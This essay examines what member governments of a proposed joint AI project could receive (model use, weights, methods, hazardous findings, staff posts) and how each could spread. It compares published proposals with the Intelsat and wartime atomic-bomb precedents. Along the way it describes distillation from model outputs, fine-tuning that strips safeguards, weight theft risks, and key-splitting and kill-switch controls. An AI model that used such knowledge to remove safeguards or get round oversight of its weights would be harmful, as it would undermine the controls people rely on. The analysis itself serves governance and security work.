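# Member states' access to the results of a joint AI project, and the risk of proliferation

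## What members could receive, and how it could spread

In a joint AI project, several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Those that take part under its founding agreement are its member states. Today a handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models. Researchers have proposed moving that work, or the riskiest part of it, into a shared institution. They base their proposals on institutions such as CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly, and Intelsat, the organization through which governments set up a worldwide satellite network.

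Sharing costs is one reason for governments to want a joint project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) thought that chips, data centers and power supply for the leading models could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and that allies could share the cost with the United States. Another reason is that no single country has all the inputs. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that chip factories depend on, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korean and Japanese firms contribute to other steps. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity.

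Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also makes a political case for a joint project. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and argues that having several governments oversee one project would make it harder for any one of them to become an AI-enabled dictatorship. Pooled resources might also give the project enough of a lead to slow down or pause when it needs to. The drawbacks it lists include more bureaucracy and more actors, which could make secrets harder to keep.

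Secrecy is harder to maintain partly because members want access to the project's results. Governments that pay for the project will expect something in return, and whatever they receive could help a national program, a state's own effort to build the technology outside the joint project, or spread further. Proliferation usually means the spread of a dangerous technology, or of the ability to make it, to more actors.

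### What a member could be given

An agreement could give a member five things: use of a model, the model's weights, the methods behind it, hazardous findings, and posts for the member's own staff. Access could be tiered by member or by kind of result. The value of this access depends on what the member already has. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through many thousands of specialized chips, often for months, and running the finished model also takes chips and electricity. A member that receives the results may still lack the chips, power or skilled people that a national program needs.

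Use access is the right to send tasks to a model that someone else runs. A ministry sends a request to the project's data center, which computes the answer and sends back only that. A national program could use the model for software, data analysis or its own AI research without owning the chips that run it. The program would not have the weights or the methods, and it could not control whether the service continues.

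The project, or the state that hosts it, can end such access within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two of its newest models. It switched both models off for all customers the same day to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department later lifted its controls, and access was due to start returning on July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a foreign ministry that relied on either of the two would have had to switch to another model in the meantime.

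Cutting off a user does not take back the answers already given, and a developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the practice. Its main charge, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), was that six Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy.

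It is less clear how much distillation helps a developer. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that it lets foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But as the AI policy newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out, nobody outside the companies knows how much of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation and how much from its developers' own skill. To counter distillation, the agencies suggest that providers vary their answers, show less of the model's reasoning, or quietly route suspects to a weaker model. A company can do that to a customer, but a joint project that did it to a paying member would be secretly supplying less than it had promised.

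A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever holds a copy of them can run and modify the model. Copy access is the right to hold such a copy on one's own premises. A national program with the weights could run the model on secrets it would never send abroad, adapt it to military or intelligence work, and begin its own development from a finished product. It could also remove the safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports research in which further training on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact. The program would not have the recipe for the next model, and it would need enough chips and power to run this one at scale.

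Belfield compares transferring weights to licensed bodies in each member state with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison works for the inspectors, who would have to watch for copying and dangerous modifications. It works less well for the supplier, because a fuel supplier keeps its leverage only as long as reactors use up their fuel and need more. A model runs indefinitely on the same weights, so once the project has handed them over, it can withhold only the successor model.

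One possible compromise is a black-box arrangement, in which the recipient may use a working product but not open it or learn how it is made. For AI, that would mean hardware on the member's premises that runs the weights without exposing them. *AI Security Priorities* treats such hardware as still to be developed, and warns that even today's most advanced protected computing depends on dozens of components and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights. A member state that held the hardware would have plenty of time to attack it.

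Methods are the knowledge needed to train the project's model again: algorithms, data preparation, training procedures and engineering practice. Know-how access is the right to learn these methods, which may come through documents, licenses or staff who work in the project. Methods become outdated as the field advances, but they help with the next model as well as the present one, and no government can withdraw them once a foreign laboratory has learned them.

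Documents and know-how do not supply chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, or 8 percent, according to leaked remarks reported by Transformer in July 2026. He may have had reasons to stress the shortage, but DeepSeek has plenty of know-how. Belfield projected in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 might take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about the output of the largest nuclear plants. If that is right, few members could train such a model alone, even with every document from the project. But the projection assumes, as Belfield says, no large improvement in algorithms. A joint project would work on such improvements, so its most valuable know-how may be the part that reduces the number of chips needed.

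Hazardous findings are results whose disclosure could help someone cause serious harm, such as an unpatched software flaw or a dangerous capability found in testing. They are less useful than weights or methods for training a model. A national program would learn from them what a model of a given size can do, and an intelligence service could use a software flaw directly. A state would usually still need the model to exploit a capability that testers found. A project cannot recall a warning about a finding after sending it, although a software flaw loses most of its usefulness once the software's maker fixes it.

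Withholding such findings is also dangerous, because the member whose hospitals run the faulty software needs to know. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a reporting system for a project under the US government alone. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. The reports would go to the project's leadership, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team, all of which answer to one state. A joint project would have to decide whether the other governments should also receive the reports, and how soon. Intelligence services work by need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person receives only the secrets his or her duties require. Applied to states, the rule would give a member the details of a flaw if it had systems to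 repair, regardless of how much it had paid into the project.

Staff posts place a member's own researchers and engineers inside the project, where they learn its methods, including practical knowledge that nobody writes down, such as why a training run failed. This expertise is the hardest thing for a national program to get from documents, though returning staff bring no chips with them and each may have seen only part of the work. The project can end a post overnight (the American order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees), but the person keeps the knowledge they gained.

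Researchers who work at a joint project need not have access to everything there. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which considers a shared laboratory for AI safety research, suggests dividing information into silos and matching access to the task. Researchers who design tests for dangerous capabilities can work by using a model without having its weights. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models.

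### Four routes from access to proliferation

The most direct route to proliferation is for a member to build its own system from what it receives. It might retrain a copy of the weights, use its access to the project's model to distill a new one, or repeat the methods in a data center at home. Some of this may be lawful, since an agreement that invites members to adapt a model for national purposes already allows retraining. Instead of withholding knowledge, the agreement could restrict what members do with it, for instance by forbidding large training runs outside the project, but someone would have to verify that members comply.

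Staff can carry knowledge home without breaking any rule, for example when a researcher's secondment ends and they take a job in a ministry or a national company. Staff can also be spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the American-led wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Belfield thinks he was perhaps the project's most important spy, but adds that several of the others were American, so a ban on foreigners would not have kept them out. Strict vetting and closed workplaces reduce the danger, but Belfield expects them to hurt recruitment and slow research.

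A third party can also steal the weights from a member. Every additional copy gives a thief another place to try, and a thief who can tell which member is least secure will start there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site independently has a 2 percent risk of having its copy stolen in a year. With ten sites, the risk that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If one of the ten has a 20 percent risk instead, the total rises to 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.80, or about 33 percent.

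The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but cited research that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is only limited reassurance, because victims may not notice a theft or may not announce it. The record also comes from companies that guard their own models, not from a group of governments that each hold a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favors keeping weights in a few buildings and warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

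Finally, a member may stay in the project while preparing to leave. It trains its people at shared expense, builds data centers at home, and withdraws when it no longer needs the others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that if members raise their contributions step by step, the sums become so large that a participant is unlikely to be hiding a project of similar size, and the others can withhold money if they become suspicious. This is a good argument about a rival that starts from nothing, but a member that already has the weights or the methods could manage with a much smaller project. It might not have to hide much, because data centers have many ordinary uses.

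### The risk of giving too little

The risk of proliferation is a reason to give members as little as possible, preferably something the project can take back. But a state that gets too little from the project may prefer its outside option, which is what it can expect if it doesn't join or if it leaves. It could then build AI alone or with others.

Belfield sketches how American allies might build their own AI project by combining Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He considers this very much a second-best option, not least because East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defense against China, but credible enough to give the allies some leverage. Forethought lists a rival program, an "Airbus for AGI" named after the European aircraft maker, among the threats that excluded democracies could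 make. It also considers their position weak, because if the United States would otherwise build AGI by itself, countries that refuse a modest offer may end up with nothing.

The project prefers to grant use access because it can revoke it, but that also gives members reason to distrust the arrangement. After the American order of June 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the subject of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), a report in Estonian. One would expect this reaction from a government that has just learned how its access can end, though one minister's remark does not amount to a national program to build leading models, and the report does not attribute the investment to the order.

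Governments have faced this choice before, in nuclear technology, military aircraft and influenza research. Four questions make those cases comparable with one another and with AI:

- Who was entitled to what, under the agreement as the parties signed it?
- What did the project, or its strongest member, withhold in practice?
- What did the members then build, and would they have built it anyway?
- Who joined, who refused and who left, and how much did the terms of access have to do with it?

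## What the AI proposals would give their members

No group of governments has yet set up a joint AI project, so the access terms exist only in proposals. Four of these are detailed enough to compare. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single secure institution to do all the world's most advanced AI research while its members ban such work everywhere else. Forethought's plan, written by William MacAskill, is for an "Intelsat for AGI" that the United States and eight allies would found. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to corporations and let foreign governments buy shares in them, so his model is more an alternative to a joint project than a version of one.

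| Proposal | Use of models | Weights | Methods | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Results of narrow scientific systems first, general systems later if they prove safe | No rule | Outside researchers see only what the institution has vetted | A share of the economic gains |
| Intelsat for AGI | Paid access to models that the organization chooses to open | Split among the founders; release takes a two-thirds vote | The organization owns them | Profits, votes, the right to buy advanced chips |
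| Allied partnership | Access through a central service | Possibly a copy for a licensed body in each country | No promise | Chips that the project has finished with |
| Open global investment | As a customer, if the host state allows it | No promise | No promise | Dividends and shareholder votes |

None of the four proposals promises member governments access to know-how. Only Hausenloy and colleagues explain at any length why a project should keep its research from its own members.

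### Keeping the research inside

MAGIC would work in one facility, on computers cut off from the internet. Its scientists would pass strict background checks and see only their own part of the research. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison and accept a ban on similar AI work after they leave.

The secrecy extends to members because MAGIC's safety research could itself be hazardous. MAGIC's purpose is to find safer designs, and one way to do that is to get the same capability from smaller neural networks, since nobody fully understands how these networks work. If that technique leaked, a developer elsewhere could apply it to the largest networks and produce a far more capable model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries.

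Vetting also helps keep the ban enforceable. Members would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power, and cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would refuse to run them. This works only as long as a dangerous model needs a lot of computing power. Every leaked improvement in efficiency lets someone train a more capable model without exceeding the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time.

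Members of MAGIC would receive finished results. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sharing a medical discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it after a safety check. General-purpose systems might follow if MAGIC learned to control them, and members could then deploy them and share the profits. The proposal does not specify whether members would hold the weights of such a system or only send tasks to it, which would greatly affect the risk of proliferation.

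The proposal admits that wide membership conflicts with security, so it calls for broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. It claims that states without access to the internal research would still have strong incentives to join, because of the economic benefits and the greater global safety.

This is plausible for a country that could never have built advanced AI itself and gives up little by joining. It is much less obvious for a country with a serious AI industry, which would have to close part of that industry and then trust an institution whose work it cannot see. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and their precedents don't settle the question. One is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those countries could switch to a substitute, and no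 central laboratory kept making the banned chemicals in secret. Another is the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project, which Klaus Fuchs and others broke.

MAGIC is supposed to stop building whenever it cannot show that its models are safe, but a government without access to the research could not easily tell whether MAGIC had stopped. The government might rely on its own nationals working there, since scientists would be selected with regard to international representation as far as possible. But those scientists would work in separate compartments and face prison if they told their government what they had seen.

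### Use, chips and shares

In an Intelsat for AGI, the organization would own the models and all other intellectual property. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy the most advanced chips. They would also get what the plan gives non-members "in good standing", meaning countries that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Those countries could pay to use models that the organization had made available, trade in AI products, and rely on a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, joining would therefore not give a country any more access to use the models, because non-members in good standing could buy the same service.

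The right to buy chips would help a national program more than any of this. Forethought would invite China to join as a non-founding member, and the draft treaty gives founders and later members the same benefits, so China could buy chips too. In return, members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the organization approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That limit is about fifty times Belfield's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A member could run a substantial national program within the rules and would presumably keep its chips if it left.

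Belfield's partnership would give its members less say but possibly more of the technology. The United States would make the decisions, and its allies could object or withdraw. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security. Members could use the finished model through a central service, or a licensed company or agency in each country could hold the weights, adapt them and sell access there. This is the only one of the four proposals that considers allowing a copy of the weights in every member country.

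The project would also pass on used chips. It would buy the newest generation, perhaps all of it, and sell or transfer those chips to the licensed bodies once it had moved on to the next. Belfield expects a new round of investment every one to two years, which suggests that the members' hardware would be about that far behind. He also expects a joint project to tell its members when a large training run will take place, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which data it will use. He values this because it makes a training run harder to hide. It would also give members a little know-how, since the choice of data is part of the method.

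In Bostrom's model, a foreign government gets a financial stake, perhaps up to 20 percent, in an American company that develops AGI. The company could issue several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If a hypothetical company had 1 billion ordinary shares with one vote each and 2 million founders' shares with a thousand votes each, the founders' shares would be 0.2 percent of the total but carry two thirds of the votes. A government with a fifth of the ordinary shares would collect almost 20 percent of the dividends but cast only 200 million of the 3 billion votes, or 6.7 percent.

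Owning a share does not entitle the owner to the product. Bostrom thinks the host government may restrict sales of AI abroad, and that a rival such as China may continue its own program even if it has invested heavily in the American one. He claims only that ownership might make such programs less urgent or smaller, and that the alternatives to his model would give rivals even stronger reasons to compete.

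Shareholding spreads very little knowledge, but the measures that protect shareholders could spread more. Bostrom suggests placing data centers, and possibly model weights, in other countries to make it harder for the US government to confiscate the company. The host governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. This would reassure investors, but storing weights abroad would also put copies within reach of several more governments.

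Belfield thinks the allies' fallback, a project without the United States, could be built around the €100 billion that the European Commission was reportedly considering for AI research over five to seven years, on the model of CERN. No dominant partner would set the terms, so the members would have to bargain over access among themselves. The Netherlands, which supplies chip-making machines, might ask for quite different access than a country that mainly contributed money would.

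### Who could release the weights

Under Forethought's plan, releasing a model's weights would be a major decision requiring two thirds of the votes, and votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies could not vote.

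If governments own all the equity, the United States can block any release, because everyone else together has only 48 percent. To approve a release, it needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15, so if all the founders vote together, they reach 67 percent and pass it by a third of a point. If the eight have equal stakes of 1.875 points each, one refusal would leave them short. But the United States could also win with the 10 points of the countries in good standing and 4.7 of the points on sale, even if all eight other founders voted no.

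The plan's main text guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, with one vote each. Six of the nine would have to agree, so any four could stop a release. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this condition, an omission that matters more to the allies than a few percentage points of equity would.

Company shares make the threshold for a release harder to work out, because the plan doesn't make clear whether it is two thirds of all equity or two thirds of the equity that can vote.

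| Equity held by companies | Points the US needs from others, if all equity counts | Points the US needs from others, if only voting equity counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 11.5% | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| 23% | 14.7 | None |

If companies bought the full 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could release the weights on its own. It would reach two thirds once companies held 22 percent. If all equity counted, the same purchases would help the allies, because the other founders could block a release with their 15 percent. At most 77 percent of the equity could be voted in favor, and a release would need 66.7 percent.

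Unsold shares pose the same problem. The organization would sell the 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs, and if unsold shares don't count, the United States would begin with a two-thirds majority alone. Counting each founder equally would solve this too, if the treaty included that rule.

### Splitting the weights among nine founders

A vote does not physically prevent a government from taking a model. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States, and Forethought worries that the US government might seize them once AGI exists. Its plan would therefore encrypt the weights, if that is technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require at least two thirds of the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits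 a secret so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

For example, the secret might be the number 7, which any two of three people should be able to recover. Each person gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so the holders of (1, 10) and (3, 16) can work out its slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and go back one step from x = 1 to the axis, where y = 10 − 3 = 7. Someone who has only (1, 10) can draw a line from that point to any height on the axis, so the secret could still be any number. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, because with ordinary whole numbers a single point could give hints about the secret.

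A scheme that requires three people would use a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. A scheme that requires six would use a curve of the form y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where s is the secret, and give each of the nine founders a point on it. In practice the secret would probably be the key that decrypts the weights, because each share is as long as the secret and a key is much shorter than a large model.

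Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of these leave out the United States. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan, for example, could decrypt the model against American wishes if they had the encrypted file, even though the voting rule gives the United States a veto over releasing the weights. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, but this is easy to fix. If the United States held four shares, each of the others held one, and decryption took nine of the twelve, the eight others could not decrypt the model alone and the United States would still need five of them.

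Splitting works well for a stored model, such as one the founders have finished but decided not to deploy, but it protects a model in use much less. Ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so once the founders agree to offer a service from American data centers, those data centers hold a working copy that the operator can access unless special hardware hides it. Training has the same weakness because the weights are unencrypted when they are created at the training site, and anyone who copies them then doesn't need the other founders' shares.

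The methods for training the models would also remain exposed. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models, and their staff would know how to train a model again. If the US government took over the project, it would have half of the project's computing power and probably most of its engineers. Even if it lost access to every stored model, it could train a new one, although the delay might matter a great deal to the other member states.

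Two of the proposals add switches that would stop the machines. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers, though Forethought notes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. A milder variant in the same footnote would give each founder a fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy its own. Bostrom suggests that a group of countries send signed messages to the data centers at regular intervals, and that the machines run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stop sending them to halt the project. Belfield describes a related control for training, in which chips start a large run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. None of these controls can recall a copy of the weights that someone has already moved to other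 machines, but Belfield's makes it harder to use stolen methods on the project's own chips.

### What Intelsat's members received

Forethought's plan takes its name and its weighted votes from Intelsat, the only precedent here with decades of experience. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's early history. In 1962 the United States set up Comsat, a private company under government influence, to organize a worldwide satellite system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by the moon landing in 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

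The allies had little leverage. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized their technology was not good enough. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and Comsat managed the system. But important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, and on some matters this fell to 8.5 if sixty days passed without agreement. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

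In return for their investment, members received satellite service, a return on capital and the right to own their ground stations. They could also expect contracts in proportion to their investment if their firms were competitive on price and quality. They had free access to all inventions, technical data and information (know-how access), and the study counts access to the underlying technology among the main benefits for the Europeans. For AI, the study suggests that a few founders might have "full technological access" and later members less. The plan that Forethought published in 2026 also has founders and later members, but its draft treaty does not promise either group technological access.

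Outside the agreement, the United States was much less generous. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965) informed the agencies concerned that President Johnson had approved a policy on helping foreign countries develop communications satellites. The following year the United States offered to help the European Launcher Development Organization, which was trying to build a European rocket. *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) made that help subject to the satellite policy and to a separate policy against spreading ballistic missiles.

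The revised satellite policy, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), allowed the United States to refuse technology critical to a communications satellite if it judged that the recipient would use it in a way inconsistent with a single global system. The restriction covered complete satellites and rockets, detailed engineering drawings, production techniques and launches, including launches of experimental satellites. Officials did not have to believe an applicant's stated intentions and could deny an export license. These terms would apply to a venture such as Symphonie, the communications satellite project of France and West Germany, if it asked for American parts or an American rocket.

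Rostow exempted whatever the United States had to disclose under Article 10(f) of the 1964 Special Agreement, which accompanied the main Intelsat agreement. The United States could therefore keep its promise to share information and still refuse much of what a member needed for its own satellite. The policy was confidential at the time, so a member that read only the Intelsat agreements would not have known its full position.

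The policy also encouraged selected allies to use the American defense satellite system, at their own expense, so that they would not develop their own. The United States limited this access to vital security needs that commercial satellites could not meet. US arms export rules also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from American military systems.

As the signatories had expected, American dominance did not last. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* came into force on February 12, 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over the following years, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s. Even so,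 Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

Members had extensive rights to information for years without quickly building a serious rival, while the United States controlled the rockets. The free technical data alone does not explain the later competitors, because European governments were already doing their own satellite research, the technology became more widely available over time, and the permanent agreement provided a legal route to separate systems.

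Intelsat set out to share its technology, so it is a weaker guide to whether a project could keep technology from its own members. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader objected that preventing diffusion in a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. The paper leaves proliferation to future work.

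In AI, the closest equivalent to a rocket is probably the advanced chip, which a country can't get from technical information alone. On that comparison, Forethought's plan reverses the Intelsat arrangement. Intelsat shared technical information while the United States could refuse a launch, but an Intelsat for AGI would keep its methods secret and sell chips to its members. It would then depend on inspectors to find any training run above the limit, and on its methods not leaking to governments that already had the hardware to use them.

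## The wartime atomic bomb project and its British, Canadian and French participants

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out whether an atomic bomb was possible. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had predicted the year before that a fairly small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would explode. A British committee code-named MAUD then concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the Americans received copies of its reports. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, which draws on Margaret Gowing's official history, President Roosevelt then ordered an all-out program and endorsed a complete exchange of information with Britain, but the British hesitated to merge the two projects.

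Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge, proposed closer cooperation in August 1942. By then the US Army had taken over the American work, and Britain probably seemed to have little left to contribute. The Army's security rules soon limited the exchange of information to one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water in reactors. British officials considered building a bomb alone but concluded that it would come too late to affect the war in Europe. Their alternative to cooperation had become very weak in about a year, and they had to ask to rejoin a project they had helped to start.

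### What the Quebec Agreement promised

Churchill took the matter up with Roosevelt, and on August 19, 1943, the two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) has three rules on information:

- Members of a new Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything, on all parts of the project.
- In scientific research and development, there would be "full and effective interchange" between people in the two countries who worked on the same part of the field.
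- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve separate arrangements wherever these seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible.

The second rule applied the need-to-know principle to countries. British scientists were entitled to information about a part of the project only if they worked on it. Since the Americans ran most of the laboratories and plants, they could limit what Britain learned by limiting where its scientists worked.

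The third rule covered the knowledge a country most needs to make its own bombs. It made sharing depend on whether it would speed up the joint project, so Britain could not demand plant designs by arguing that it would need them after the war. Britain also let the US president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it would get in peacetime. Neither country could pass information to another country without the other's consent.

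The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement, but Churchill suggested a seat for its minister C. D. Howe and Roosevelt accepted, according to Churchill's letter to the Canadian prime minister in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The agreement had no clause on whether the two countries would help each other make weapons after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. They recorded this in an informal note. After Roosevelt's death in 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

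### Compartments at the American sites

General Leslie Groves took charge of the American program, the Manhattan Project, in September 1942. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he says he made sure that everyone understood their own part of the work and nothing else. Under this compartmentalization, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project.

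The practice began before he arrived. In *Summer 1942 in Chicago*, Goldschmidt, a French chemist on loan from the British, recalls a meeting he attended on August 20, 1942. Glenn Seaborg announced there that his team had seen a compound of plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. Edward Teller, who headed the theoretical physicists, asked which compound it was, and Seaborg replied that the rules did not let him say.

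Such rules protect secrets by separating people who could help one another. Scientists resented them, and Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, so that its groups could discuss difficult problems together. Information therefore moved more freely between groups at the site with the most valuable knowledge of weapons. The proposed AI laboratory MAGIC would also divide up its research, and it would probably come under the same pressure to let groups share information when its researchers got stuck.

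Britain sent 19 scientists to Los Alamos and about 35 to Berkeley to work on enriching uranium. Those at Los Alamos joined existing groups, except the ones that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Six of them led joint groups. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that focus a blast inward to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly. William Penney, a mathematician, worked on explosives.

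The project could hardly use British scientists without teaching them how the bomb worked. General Groves often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it. If he was right, the Americans shared a lot of know-how in return for help they didn't strictly need. But Groves valued secrecy so highly that he was not a neutral judge.

### The cut-off of 1946

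In November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what it meant. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would speed up its own program. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help build a plutonium plant.

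Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, summarized this dispute for the State Department. Britain had meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. American officials hesitated to help with them in a country so exposed in a future war. They also worried that the United Nations Charter would require a new agreement to be public, which could upset negotiations on international control of atomic energy.

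Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which prohibited cooperation with other countries on the design of nuclear weapons. Britain had supplied early research and trained staff to the project, but now had no legal way to receive the results it most wanted.

Britain still had some leverage because it shared control of the uranium supply with the United States. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American program ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and let the partners exchange information in nine agreed areas. Arneson concedes that even in those areas the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked. Britain's control over uranium had persuaded the United States to negotiate again, but it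 did not get Britain the weapon designs.

### Why Britain built its own bomb

Britain's loss of access to American atomic work only partly explains its decision to build a bomb. Attlee convened a cabinet committee on atomic policy, which he called his "Atom Bomb Committee," on August 10, 1945, four days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Britain decided on large plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off British access. The formal decision to make bombs came afterward, on January 8, 1947. Lost access was one reason for it, but ministers also feared that the United States would retreat into isolation and that Britain would stop being a great power.

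The cut-off gave the program another purpose. According to *Test of Greatness*, a London Review of Books review of Brian Cathcart's history of the British bomb, the weapon was really meant to persuade the United States to restore the cooperation Britain had lost, by showing that Britain was worth sharing with. That purpose makes little sense without the 1946 act, although the government would still have had its other reasons to build a bomb.

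Wartime access strongly shaped how Britain built its own atomic bomb. Penney, who led the work, probably came home from Los Alamos with a clear idea of the principles and components of a plutonium bomb and of how to test one. The non-American scientists there were officially not allowed to take notes, but they remembered enough for Britain to set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, a design it knew would work. Penney's staff filled the gaps by improvising and by questioning visiting American scientists.

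According to the review, Penney did not know how to produce plutonium in quantity, or how to design and assemble a plutonium weapon. The Americans had partly intended the first gap when they kept British scientists away from the preparation of plutonium. The second is more surprising, since several of his British colleagues had worked on assembly at Los Alamos, but people who had worked on one part of the weapon may still have had a lot to learn before they could build a whole one.

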